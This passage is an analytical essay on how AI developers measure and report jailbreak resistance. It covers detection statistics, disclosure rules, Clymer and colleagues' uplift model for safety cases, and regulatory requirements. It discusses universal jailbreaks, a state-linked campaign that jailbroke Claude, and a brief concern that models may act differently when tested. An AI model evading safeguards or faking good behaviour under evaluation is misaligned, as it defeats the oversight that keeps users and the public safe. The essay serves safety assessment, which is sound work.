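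Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse describes most of these channels. The company ran a bounty program, paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and used slower, more powerful classifiers to search past traffic for jailbreaks that the live filters had missed.

Counts of flagged traffic are hard to interpret because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of a million conversations involve a working jailbreak, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000. It will flag about 1,009 conversations, and only nine of them will involve a working jailbreak. If the total doubles next month, the cause could be more attacks, a change in ordinary users' questions or a more sensitive monitor. A developer has to review the flagged conversations before they can learn much about attackers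 from the count.

Confirmed cases are more informative, but they include only misuse that somebody noticed. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated it over the next ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. Those ten days are a measure of response time. The time to detect, from the first successful misuse to the first alert, is harder to establish because nobody noticed the first misuse when it happened.

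Repair times are easier to measure. Anthropic reported in 2025 that adjusting the classifiers can often fix a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, while a flaw that requires a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. In one experiment, the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the attacks in the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced science questions. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

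This is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly repair a flaw and stop later attempts of a similar kind. But both halves came from the same red-teaming exercise, so the result is little evidence of how long the company would need to respond to a class of attack it had never seen. Anthropic expects that some attacks will get around such repairs entirely.

The company combined these considerations into a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. It did not turn this into a probability of catastrophe, which it said nobody could yet state with confidence. The forecast is useful because anyone can test it by logging the dates on which such jailbreaks appear and stop working.

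### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Developers can also point out that nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with their models. Someone would almost certainly notice mass deaths from a weapon, even if investigators never learned that an AI model had helped. The absence of such an event is therefore evidence, but the record is short.

Anthropic's stricter protections date from May 2025. Under the same formula used for clean testing hours, eighteen months without a catastrophe gives a 95% upper bound of two catastrophes per year. A safety case needs an upper bound many orders of magnitude lower.

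If attempts are rare, the record is even weaker evidence about the safeguards. Suppose capable people try to cause a catastrophe with a model once every five years on average, and always succeed. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 18 months would still be 74%. An attempt may also take months or years to prepare, so someone who obtained dangerous help in 2026 might not act on it until later.

Smaller successes are more common than catastrophes, but live safeguards, by definition, miss every successful evasion. If later checks find a fraction *d* of these evasions, a year with none found gives an upper bound of 3/*d* on the expected number per year. If *d* is 10%, the bound is 30. If nobody has measured *d*, finding none in a year gives no bound.

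A developer can estimate *d* in two ways. One is to run monitoring on bounty participants, who are known to be attacking the system, and see how many it catches, as Anthropic planned to do. Participants have little reason to hide, so the result may be too optimistic for real attackers. The other is capture–recapture, which compares what two detection channels find. Suppose monitoring finds 40 working jailbreaks in a year and outsiders report 10, four of which monitoring had already found. Since monitoring found four of those 10, it catches roughly 40% of jailbreaks, and the total is about 100, of which 54 escaped both channels. Jailbreaks that their users keep secret are likely to escape both, so the true total is probably higher.

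### How reporting rules distort the record

This calculation requires outsiders to report what they find and the developer to count it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argues that neither can be relied on. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

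In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. If a company doesn't process such messages, a low number of confirmed reports isn't evidence about how well its safeguards work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record could help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence for this explanation.

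The bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks record findings, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's extends to flaws it has already fixed. Some skilled people decline to sign, so the reports come from a narrower group than the attackers. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Outsiders therefore can't compare the companies' findings, and a flaw that one company has fixed may remain in another's models.

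The developers also decide how serious each report is, often using unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises its resistance to red teams has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as less serious. This could affect the estimate of unknown classes most, because criteria written for familiar attacks may not fit a new one. If a developer dismissed nine of the 12 one-off reports in the first example as minor, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 6% to 1.6%.

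Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this debate because both work for organisations that look for such flaws. They accept the main argument for confidentiality, that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone use it. They propose a limited period of secrecy, after which researchers could describe their findings in general terms. Google has defended its own approach by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

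Anthropic has adopted a more open arrangement for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive jailbreak reports, grade them by one standard, and publish their number, their severity and how long each developer takes to fix them. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of researchers released a tool that sends it reports about AI systems. If such a body also published duplicate reports and recorded who found what, outsiders could make the estimates described above.

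### When repair can come in time

A developer that can't predict new attack classes may still stop the people who use them. Schwartau's rule applies again, but now detection and repair must finish before the attacker has obtained enough help. Anthropic's 2025 argument depends on meeting this deadline. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, while most repairs take days. The 2025 example safety case allows the developer a month to respond.

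Suppose an attacker needs 60 days of help. If the developer detects the jailbreak after five days and repairs it in ten more, the attacker gets only 15. The developer doesn't need to have predicted the method, but its monitoring has to work on methods it has never seen. If the monitor misses a new class of jailbreak half the time, half of these attackers get all 60 days. Monitors that check replies for harmful content are more likely to catch a new class than those that check for known attack patterns, and a developer can test this with held-out classes. Reports from outsiders can also reveal jailbreaks that the monitor missed, if someone reads them.

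A repair that takes weeks or months would last for most of the attacker's 60 days. The developer then has to restrict the model or switch it off while working on the repair. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that this is possible, but a safety case that relies on it should state who would decide and on what evidence.

Anthropic acknowledges that repair, like delay, does little against an attacker who needs only a short exchange. It forecasts public jailbreaks on one day in ten. If those days fell at random, an attacker who needed a single day of access and checked every day would have a 96% chance of getting it within a month. Cyberattacks can also do damage within hours, and in the 2025 espionage case the attackers broke into some targets before Anthropic finished banning their accounts. For harms like these, the safety case still depends on how well the live safeguards resist an attack that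 nobody has tried.

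## Turning resistance into an estimate of risk

Resistance to attack is only one input to an estimate of expected harm. In their 2025 example safety case, Clymer and colleagues work through the whole calculation for a hypothetical developer.

The example covers only novice attackers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that one of them spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. The developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards running, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

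### From testing hours to a cost curve

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the route, and hide it from the team building the safeguards. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unguarded model's. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. It then combines these curves and extrapolates beyond the tested range.

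A curve contains more information than a single time to jailbreak. One tester might need 40 hours for the first answer and a few minutes for each of the next nine, while another needs four hours for every answer. Both get ten answers in about 40 hours, but only the first has a universal jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues give the testers several advantages to make the curve conservative. Testers can start with the easiest requests, resubmit answers every five minutes, and use anything a novice could buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than the rest.

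The developer counts account bans as extra hours on the curve. If a tester gets ten requests answered in 20 hours but would have lost three accounts, and a separate team finds that replacing an account takes eight hours, the developer records 44 hours. The team can't try illegal methods, so experts have to adjust the eight hours for what a criminal could do.

The patch schedule also needs adjusting, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in an afternoon, before the daily patch. The example assumes that a real attacker benefits from only three answers a day, so the developer patches the test system after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. This makes the tested system harder to exploit than the real one, although Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative. If attackers can collect a hundred answers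 in one day and use them over the following months, the test overstates the protection.

### The uplift model

The next step converts the curve into risk. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. A person spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of that time, which reflects how soon people give up. An attempt of length *t* succeeds with probability *p*(*t*). The integral is the average chance of success across people who stop early and people who persist.

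In the model, the chance of success is *p*_none(*t*) with no assistant deployed, *p*_pre(*t*) with an unguarded assistant, and *p*_post(*t*) with a guarded one. Uplift is the risk calculated with *p*_post minus the risk calculated with *p*_none.

The paper's equation for the risk with no assistant misprints *p*_none, the term its definitions call for, as *p*_pre. Anyone who followed the printed version would subtract the risk from an unguarded assistant, so safeguards would always appear to make the uplift zero or negative.

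The developer obtains *p*_post from the cost curve:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

In this equation, *r* is the number of requests answered so far, *Q* is the number of requests per day that a novice makes to an unguarded assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* answers. A novice using the unguarded assistant reaches request *r* after *r*/*Q* days. A novice using the guarded assistant reaches the same point, with the same chance of success, *E*(*r*) days later. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by using up the novice's time.

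### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Novices make ten attempts a year, each lasting 60 days. The chance of success rises in proportion to time, and after 60 days it reaches 6% with an unguarded assistant and 1% with no assistant. Attackers make three requests a day.

If evading the safeguards takes a third of a day per request, each request takes twice as long. The attacker gets 90 answers in 60 days instead of 180, the same number a user without safeguards would get in 30 days. Each attempt therefore has a 3% chance of success. Ten attempts a year produce 0.3 expected successes, compared with 0.1 without any assistant. The uplift is 0.2 successes a year, or one additional success every five years, which is far more than anyone would accept for a large-scale harm.

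A universal jailbreak that takes two days to find and then works every time leaves 58 days for the attempt. The chance of success is 5.8% and the uplift is 0.48, almost the same as with no safeguards.

| Cost of evading the safeguards | Answers in 60 days | Chance of success | Uplift (successes per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 6.0% | 0.50 |
| One sixth of a day per request | 120 | 4.0% | 0.30 |
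| One third of a day per request | 90 | 3.0% | 0.20 |
| Two thirds of a day per request | 60 | 2.0% | 0.10 |
| Two days, once | 174 | 5.8% | 0.48 |
| Four days, once | 168 | 5.6% | 0.46 |

Whether jailbreaking takes time on every request or only once matters more here than how precisely the test measures that time. If the developer measures a third of a day per request and is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the uplift is between 0.1 and 0.3. If jailbreaking instead takes two days once, the uplift is 0.48, and doubling that time barely lowers it. Finding a universal jailbreak would have to take 30 days to limit uplift as much as a third of a day per request does.

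A short test can't distinguish the two cases. An attacker who spends a third of a day on evasion for each request has spent two days after six requests, the same total as one who spent two days on a universal jailbreak. The curves separate only with later requests. A developer could measure the time spent on the first six requests precisely and still not know whether the uplift is 0.2 or 0.48.

Averaging the testers' curves can also hide a universal jailbreak. If nine of ten testers spend a third of a day on each request and the tenth finds the two-day jailbreak, the average chance of success is 3.3% and the uplift is 0.23. That average is right only if one attacker in ten finds the jailbreak and keeps it private. Once somebody publishes it, the uplift rises to at least 0.48 for everyone who uses it.

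### Inputs that depend on judgment

The safeguard tests measure only one quantity in the model, *E*(*r*). Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist, and the chance of success without an assistant. They also estimate *p*_pre and *Q*, with some help from tests of the AI model's capabilities.

These estimates can matter more than the red team's results. In the worked example, the chance of success rose steadily with time. Suppose instead that most progress comes late in a project, so the chance rises with the square of time but still reaches 6% after 60 days. With the guarded assistant, the chance of success would then be 1.5% and the uplift only 0.05. If most progress came early and the chance rose with the square root of time, the uplift would be 0.32. The uplift differs by a factor of more than six between these two cases, even though the safeguards and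 test results are the same.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should measure harmful uplift in experiments that compare people who use a model with people who have only conventional tools. This would replace some of the guesswork, but an experiment on a whole attempt would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 6%, researchers would need about 210 people in each group. If each person spent 60 days, the two groups would need about 25,000 days of work in total. Researchers also couldn't let participants carry out a real attack. Smaller experiments on single steps are more practical, but experts would still have to judge how success at each step affects the whole attempt.

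Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. Three deserve particular attention because they could make the estimate too low:

- **The number of attempts stays the same.** The model uses one value of *a* with and without the assistant. If the assistant's existence attracts ten more people, the guarded assistant's uplift in the worked example rises from 0.2 to 0.5.
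- **The assistant affects risk only by saving time.** An assistant might also help a novice plan a more damaging attack, which would raise *D*.
- **Attackers make the same requests in the same order, whatever the safeguards.** A real attacker could look up the easy answers elsewhere. If two of every three answers are just as quick to find with a search engine, the attacker pays the evasion cost only once a day. The chance of success is then 4.5% instead of 3%, and the uplift is 0.35.

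The model can also overstate the benefit of very strong safeguards. If evading them takes more than about one and two-thirds days per request, the calculated chance of success falls below 1% and the uplift becomes negative. An attacker who noticed that the assistant was lowering their chances would stop using it, so the developer should count negative uplift as zero.

Choosing a pessimistic value for every input doesn't fully solve the problem, because the pessimism compounds. Doubling the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success multiplies the estimated risk by eight. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. They also advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the details of their toy model.

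### The one-month rule

The estimate has to stay below the threshold after release, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working throughout deployment and updates the estimate as results arrive. If the developer predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Someone halfway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed of a user who faces no safeguards. With the example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is fast enough.

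The three months depend on those settings. In the worked example, suppose a published jailbreak removes the evasion cost entirely. An attempt that ends the next day benefits for only one day, while one that ends 60 days later benefits throughout, so the annual uplift rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.5 over 60 days. If the threshold is 0.4, the developer has 40 days to respond. If it is 0.3, the developer has only 20 days, and the one-month rule fails.

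The month also starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so a developer that takes 15 days to notice the jailbreak and 30 to respond misses even the 40-day deadline. Measured repair times, often a matter of days, therefore cover only part of the delay. The simulation also assumes the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, although publicity could easily increase them.

### Harms that the model does not fit

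The argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, which are also a problem for delay and repair. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. In the worked example, if an attempt needs only about six answers over 60 days and each request takes a third of a day, the requests take up two days in total, and the chance of success is 5.8%, the same as with a universal jailbreak.

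The approach is also difficult when a harm can be carried out in many ways, as cyberattacks can, because no set of requests will represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work, since users who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. The developer then needs evidence that this inference holds.

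The model also excludes skilled groups. The safety case includes a separate claim that the assistant could raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen route. If a professional team would also benefit, the developer needs another calculation with different values for persistence, skill and money.

### The moving baseline

Uplift is a difference, so it can fall because safeguards improve or because attackers have better alternatives. *p*_none describes what people can do without the developer's assistant, which now includes using other capable models they can download.

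By late 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the leading proprietary models. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about four months for general capability in May. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These gaps come from broad sets of tests, so the gap for a particular harm could be larger or smaller.

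Attackers often don't need to jailbreak an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

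In the worked example, suppose an open-weight model raises the chance of success without the developer's assistant from 1% to 4%. The guarded assistant, at 3%, now provides no uplift. An unguarded assistant, at 6%, would have an uplift of 0.2, the same as the guarded one had before the open-weight model was available. A developer with a threshold of 0.2 could therefore remove its safeguards and still meet the threshold, even though total expected successes would have doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 a year.

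*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it, and notes that developers have no shared baseline. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' policies allow them to weaken protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

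The case for a current baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning but adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. A current baseline is suited to judging whether one release makes things worse, but it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable. A safety case should therefore also report the expected total harm and the uplift over tools available at a fixed date. Otherwise, readers could mistake a fall in uplift for better safeguards.

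### The tree of claims

The risk estimate supports only part of the safety case. In simplified form, the whole argument is:

- The assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harms above the threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one route.
  - On that route, risk stays below the threshold while the safeguards and procedures are in place.
    - The developer corrects problems within a month of identifying them.
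    - The tests and the uplift model give a cautious upper limit on risk a month ahead.
    - That limit is currently below the threshold.
  - The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The claim about the upper limit depends on the most assumptions. The requests, safeguards and red team all have to be suitable, the estimates for bans and uplift have to be cautious, and the simulation has to cover a sudden failure of the safeguards. The model also has to behave in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues supported this last assumption partly by arguing that language models didn't seem capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The 2026 framework for open-weight models reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence for this assumption than in May 2025, although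 a model that can tell the difference doesn't necessarily fake good behaviour.

Six of the 11 lowest-level claims in the full tree rely at least partly on expert assessment, so a reviewer has to decide how much confidence to place in all 11 taken together.

### Confidence in the whole argument

Five of these premises are that the requests are representative, the tested safeguards match the real ones, the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, the estimate of how much bans hinder attackers is cautious, and the other inputs to the uplift model are cautious too. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

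The five premises may not be independent, but the probability that all five are true is still at least 75%. Each has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 25%. The probability that all five are true reaches 95% only if the same circumstances would make them all false. With all 11 claims at 95%, the probability that all are true is 57% if they are independent and at least 45% even if they are not.

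These calculations are part of Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed for building and checking safety arguments for complex systems. They want each step to follow logically from the claims beneath it, so that no doubts stay hidden. Reviewers also search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The developer must answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept the remaining doubt.

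Bloomfield and Rushby also require evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite, as Kaur does for clean test runs. One measure they discuss compares the probability of the evidence *e* if a claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)].

If a red team would find nothing 95% of the time against strong safeguards and 70% of the time against weak ones, a clean result scores only 0.15. If it would find nothing only 5% of the time against weak safeguards, a clean result would score 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as low, medium and high to exact numbers, but comparing how likely a clean result is with strong and weak safeguards is useful either way.

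In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the method on part of the argument by Goemans and colleagues that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. In that part, Goemans and colleagues claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three main claims supporting this conclusion, and others to the assumptions connecting them. Overall confidence came to about 20% if all the claims and assumptions were independent. The worst-case calculation gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

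To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. The misuse example would need about 99.5% confidence in each of its 11 claims. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify confidence that high in subjective judgments about a new technology and an unpredictable future. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments but not as a trusted absolute measure of confidence.

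Adding any claim that isn't certain also lowers the overall figure, so a developer that lists its assumptions thoroughly can score worse than one that leaves out half of them. A low figure doesn't mean that the system is probably dangerous, because a system can be safe even if one premise of the argument for its safety is false. The 77% is the chance that all the premises hold, and the chance that the conclusion is true may be higher.

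More elaborate formulas have not solved these problems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier proposals for quantifying confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results when the inventors' own examples were changed. An alternative is to count resolved doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation in which 9|11 means that the developer has resolved nine of 11 identified doubts. This avoids invented probabilities but doesn't show how serious the other two doubts are.

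Doubt about the argument can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose the misuse safety case has a calculated uplift of 0.2 and a 77% chance that all its premises are true. If any premise is false, the safeguards do nothing and the uplift is 0.5. The expected uplift is 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.27. If better safeguards reduced the calculated uplift to 0.001 but the premises were no more certain, the expected uplift would still be about 0.12. Beyond some point, better test results hardly reduce the risk, and the developer would do better to check its assumptions.

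In response to concerns about uncertainty, Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise treat rigorous risk modelling as central to managing AI risk. A developer without an explicit model must still decide whether to release its system, and others will find it harder to challenge its assumptions about attackers.

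This reply is convincing when the developer uses the model to compare options. In the worked example, a universal jailbreak removes nearly all the protection whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand, so the developer should look for one before refining its estimate of the cost per request. The reply is much weaker when a release depends on the absolute figure. If the threshold is 0.1 and plausible success curves give estimates from 0.05 to 0.32, the developer can't tell from the model whether the system meets the threshold.

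## What regulators ask for and what developers have stated

A risk estimate helps with a release decision only if someone has set a threshold to compare it with. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. The European Union, California and New York now have rules on what developers must disclose about this process, but none sets a number that safeguards must reach.

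### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce "systemic risks". These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons and large cyberattacks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each such model around the time of release. The company must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also describe its test results, the access and resources its testers had, and the limitations of its safeguards.

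A Model Report is therefore close to a safety case. A number alone can't satisfy the requirement to say when the argument would fail. If a developer relies on a finding that evasion takes 40 hours, for example, it should say that the argument fails once someone publishes a working jailbreak.

The company must also build in a safety margin to allow for tests missing things, the model becoming more capable after the assessment, and people getting round the safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Suppose tests suggest that evading the safeguards takes 40 hours, and the company's argument requires at least 30. If similar estimates have been wrong by a factor of two in the past, the true figure could be 20 hours, so a margin of 10 hours is too small.

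The code requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. The more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The same figure might therefore need much more support in one Model Report than in another. But the code doesn't prescribe a number of prompts or testing hours, and companies may express their risk estimates in numbers, words or both.

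A company must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. The code requires the company to publish at most a summary of the Model Report, and only where that's needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders who want to check a jailbreak number may therefore have less information than the AI Office.

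Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use third parties to check that the safeguards work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

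A developer decides what its framework promises and then has to keep to it, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little. For example, a commitment to test safeguards against jailbreaks is easier to comply with than a commitment not to release a model that experts can jailbreak in under 40 hours.

SB 53 also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the European maximum would be $300 million.

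The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines whether this ban covers a claim about jailbreaks. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The ban plainly covers a claim about jailbreaks for bioweapons, but it may not cover one about jailbreaks for hacking if the attacker closely directs the model throughout.

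The definition also affects the baseline for measuring uplift. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't discount a dangerous answer under this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given courts a safety standard, although not a numerical one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for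 a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. False statements count as violations.

These laws use precise figures only to define which companies and harms they cover and to set reporting deadlines and penalty amounts. A developer could comply with all of these laws without measuring an attack success rate, as long as it had another credible way to assess its safeguards.

### How a true number can mislead

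SB 53 doesn't define "misleading", but American securities law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a case about a company's statements to investors, the US Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths. A child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. California's courts don't have to read SB 53 this way, but the distinction is useful for jailbreak numbers, which are often accurate but incomplete.

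In the launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers prevented the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, and noted under the graph that these tests "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards". The claim is fair with that note, but if someone quotes it without the note, it sounds like evidence of jailbreak resistance, which the tests didn't measure.

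The choice of denominator can also mislead. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Both figures can be right because most sessions have nothing to do with advanced science, but the first would mislead a biologist about how often the safeguards would interrupt their work. Anthropic later changed its biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests, so neither figure describes the current product.

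Claims can also become broader as other people repeat them. Anthropic said that outside red teams found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far". Kovacs, describing the launch, wrote that the outside testers had "failed to uncover critical bypasses". This wording drops the restriction to long-form agentic tasks and replaces "universal", which concerns how widely a jailbreak works, with "critical", which concerns how dangerous it is.

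An omission matters in a safety case if the missing fact could change the conclusion. Whether the testers tried any jailbreaks is one such fact.

### The standards developers set for themselves

The laws leave the standard open, so developers have to set it in their own frameworks. The table gives the standards from four documents published in 2025: Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the Risk Management Framework of xAI (now SpaceXAI).

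| Developer | Standard for release | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm | How large the obstacles must be, and for which attackers |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case showing that risks are "reduced to manageable levels" | What counts as manageable, and how to measure it |
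| xAI | "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20" on restricted queries | Which queries, whether users try jailbreaks, and how many attempts they get |

Only xAI's standard is numerical, and it is easy to check. If a model refuses 59 independent queries in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its answer rate is just below 5%.

But a precise standard can still be weak. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 14 wordings of a request would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. The average could also hide complete failure on one dangerous subject.

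The other three standards could be much stricter than xAI's in practice, but their wording is too imprecise to tell. So is the wording of OpenAI's aim for GPT-5.6, that finding a universal jailbreak should take considerable time and effort. The UK institute often needed only hours, but without a stated number, we can't judge whether that result meets the aim.

### Anthropic's figures from May 2025

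Anthropic set no number because it thought nobody could yet estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics. Its policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic acknowledged that someone could read this as a duty to guard against every path to harm, or to block the identified threats 100% of the time. It chose a less demanding reading, which required it to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks, and it interpreted the commitment as aiming to end that situation.

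That reading is reasonable because no safeguard could meet the strictest one. But Anthropic wrote the policy, interpreted it, ran most of the tests and decided that it had passed. In the nuclear industry, an independent regulator would have challenged at least the interpretation.

The report contains several precise figures. Before release, Anthropic measured how often its new classifiers blocked either a prompt or the reply to it:

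- 64.6% on WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge
- 72.3% on a public test of practical virology
- 100% on questions from an internal trial about planning an attack
- 99.7% on about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions

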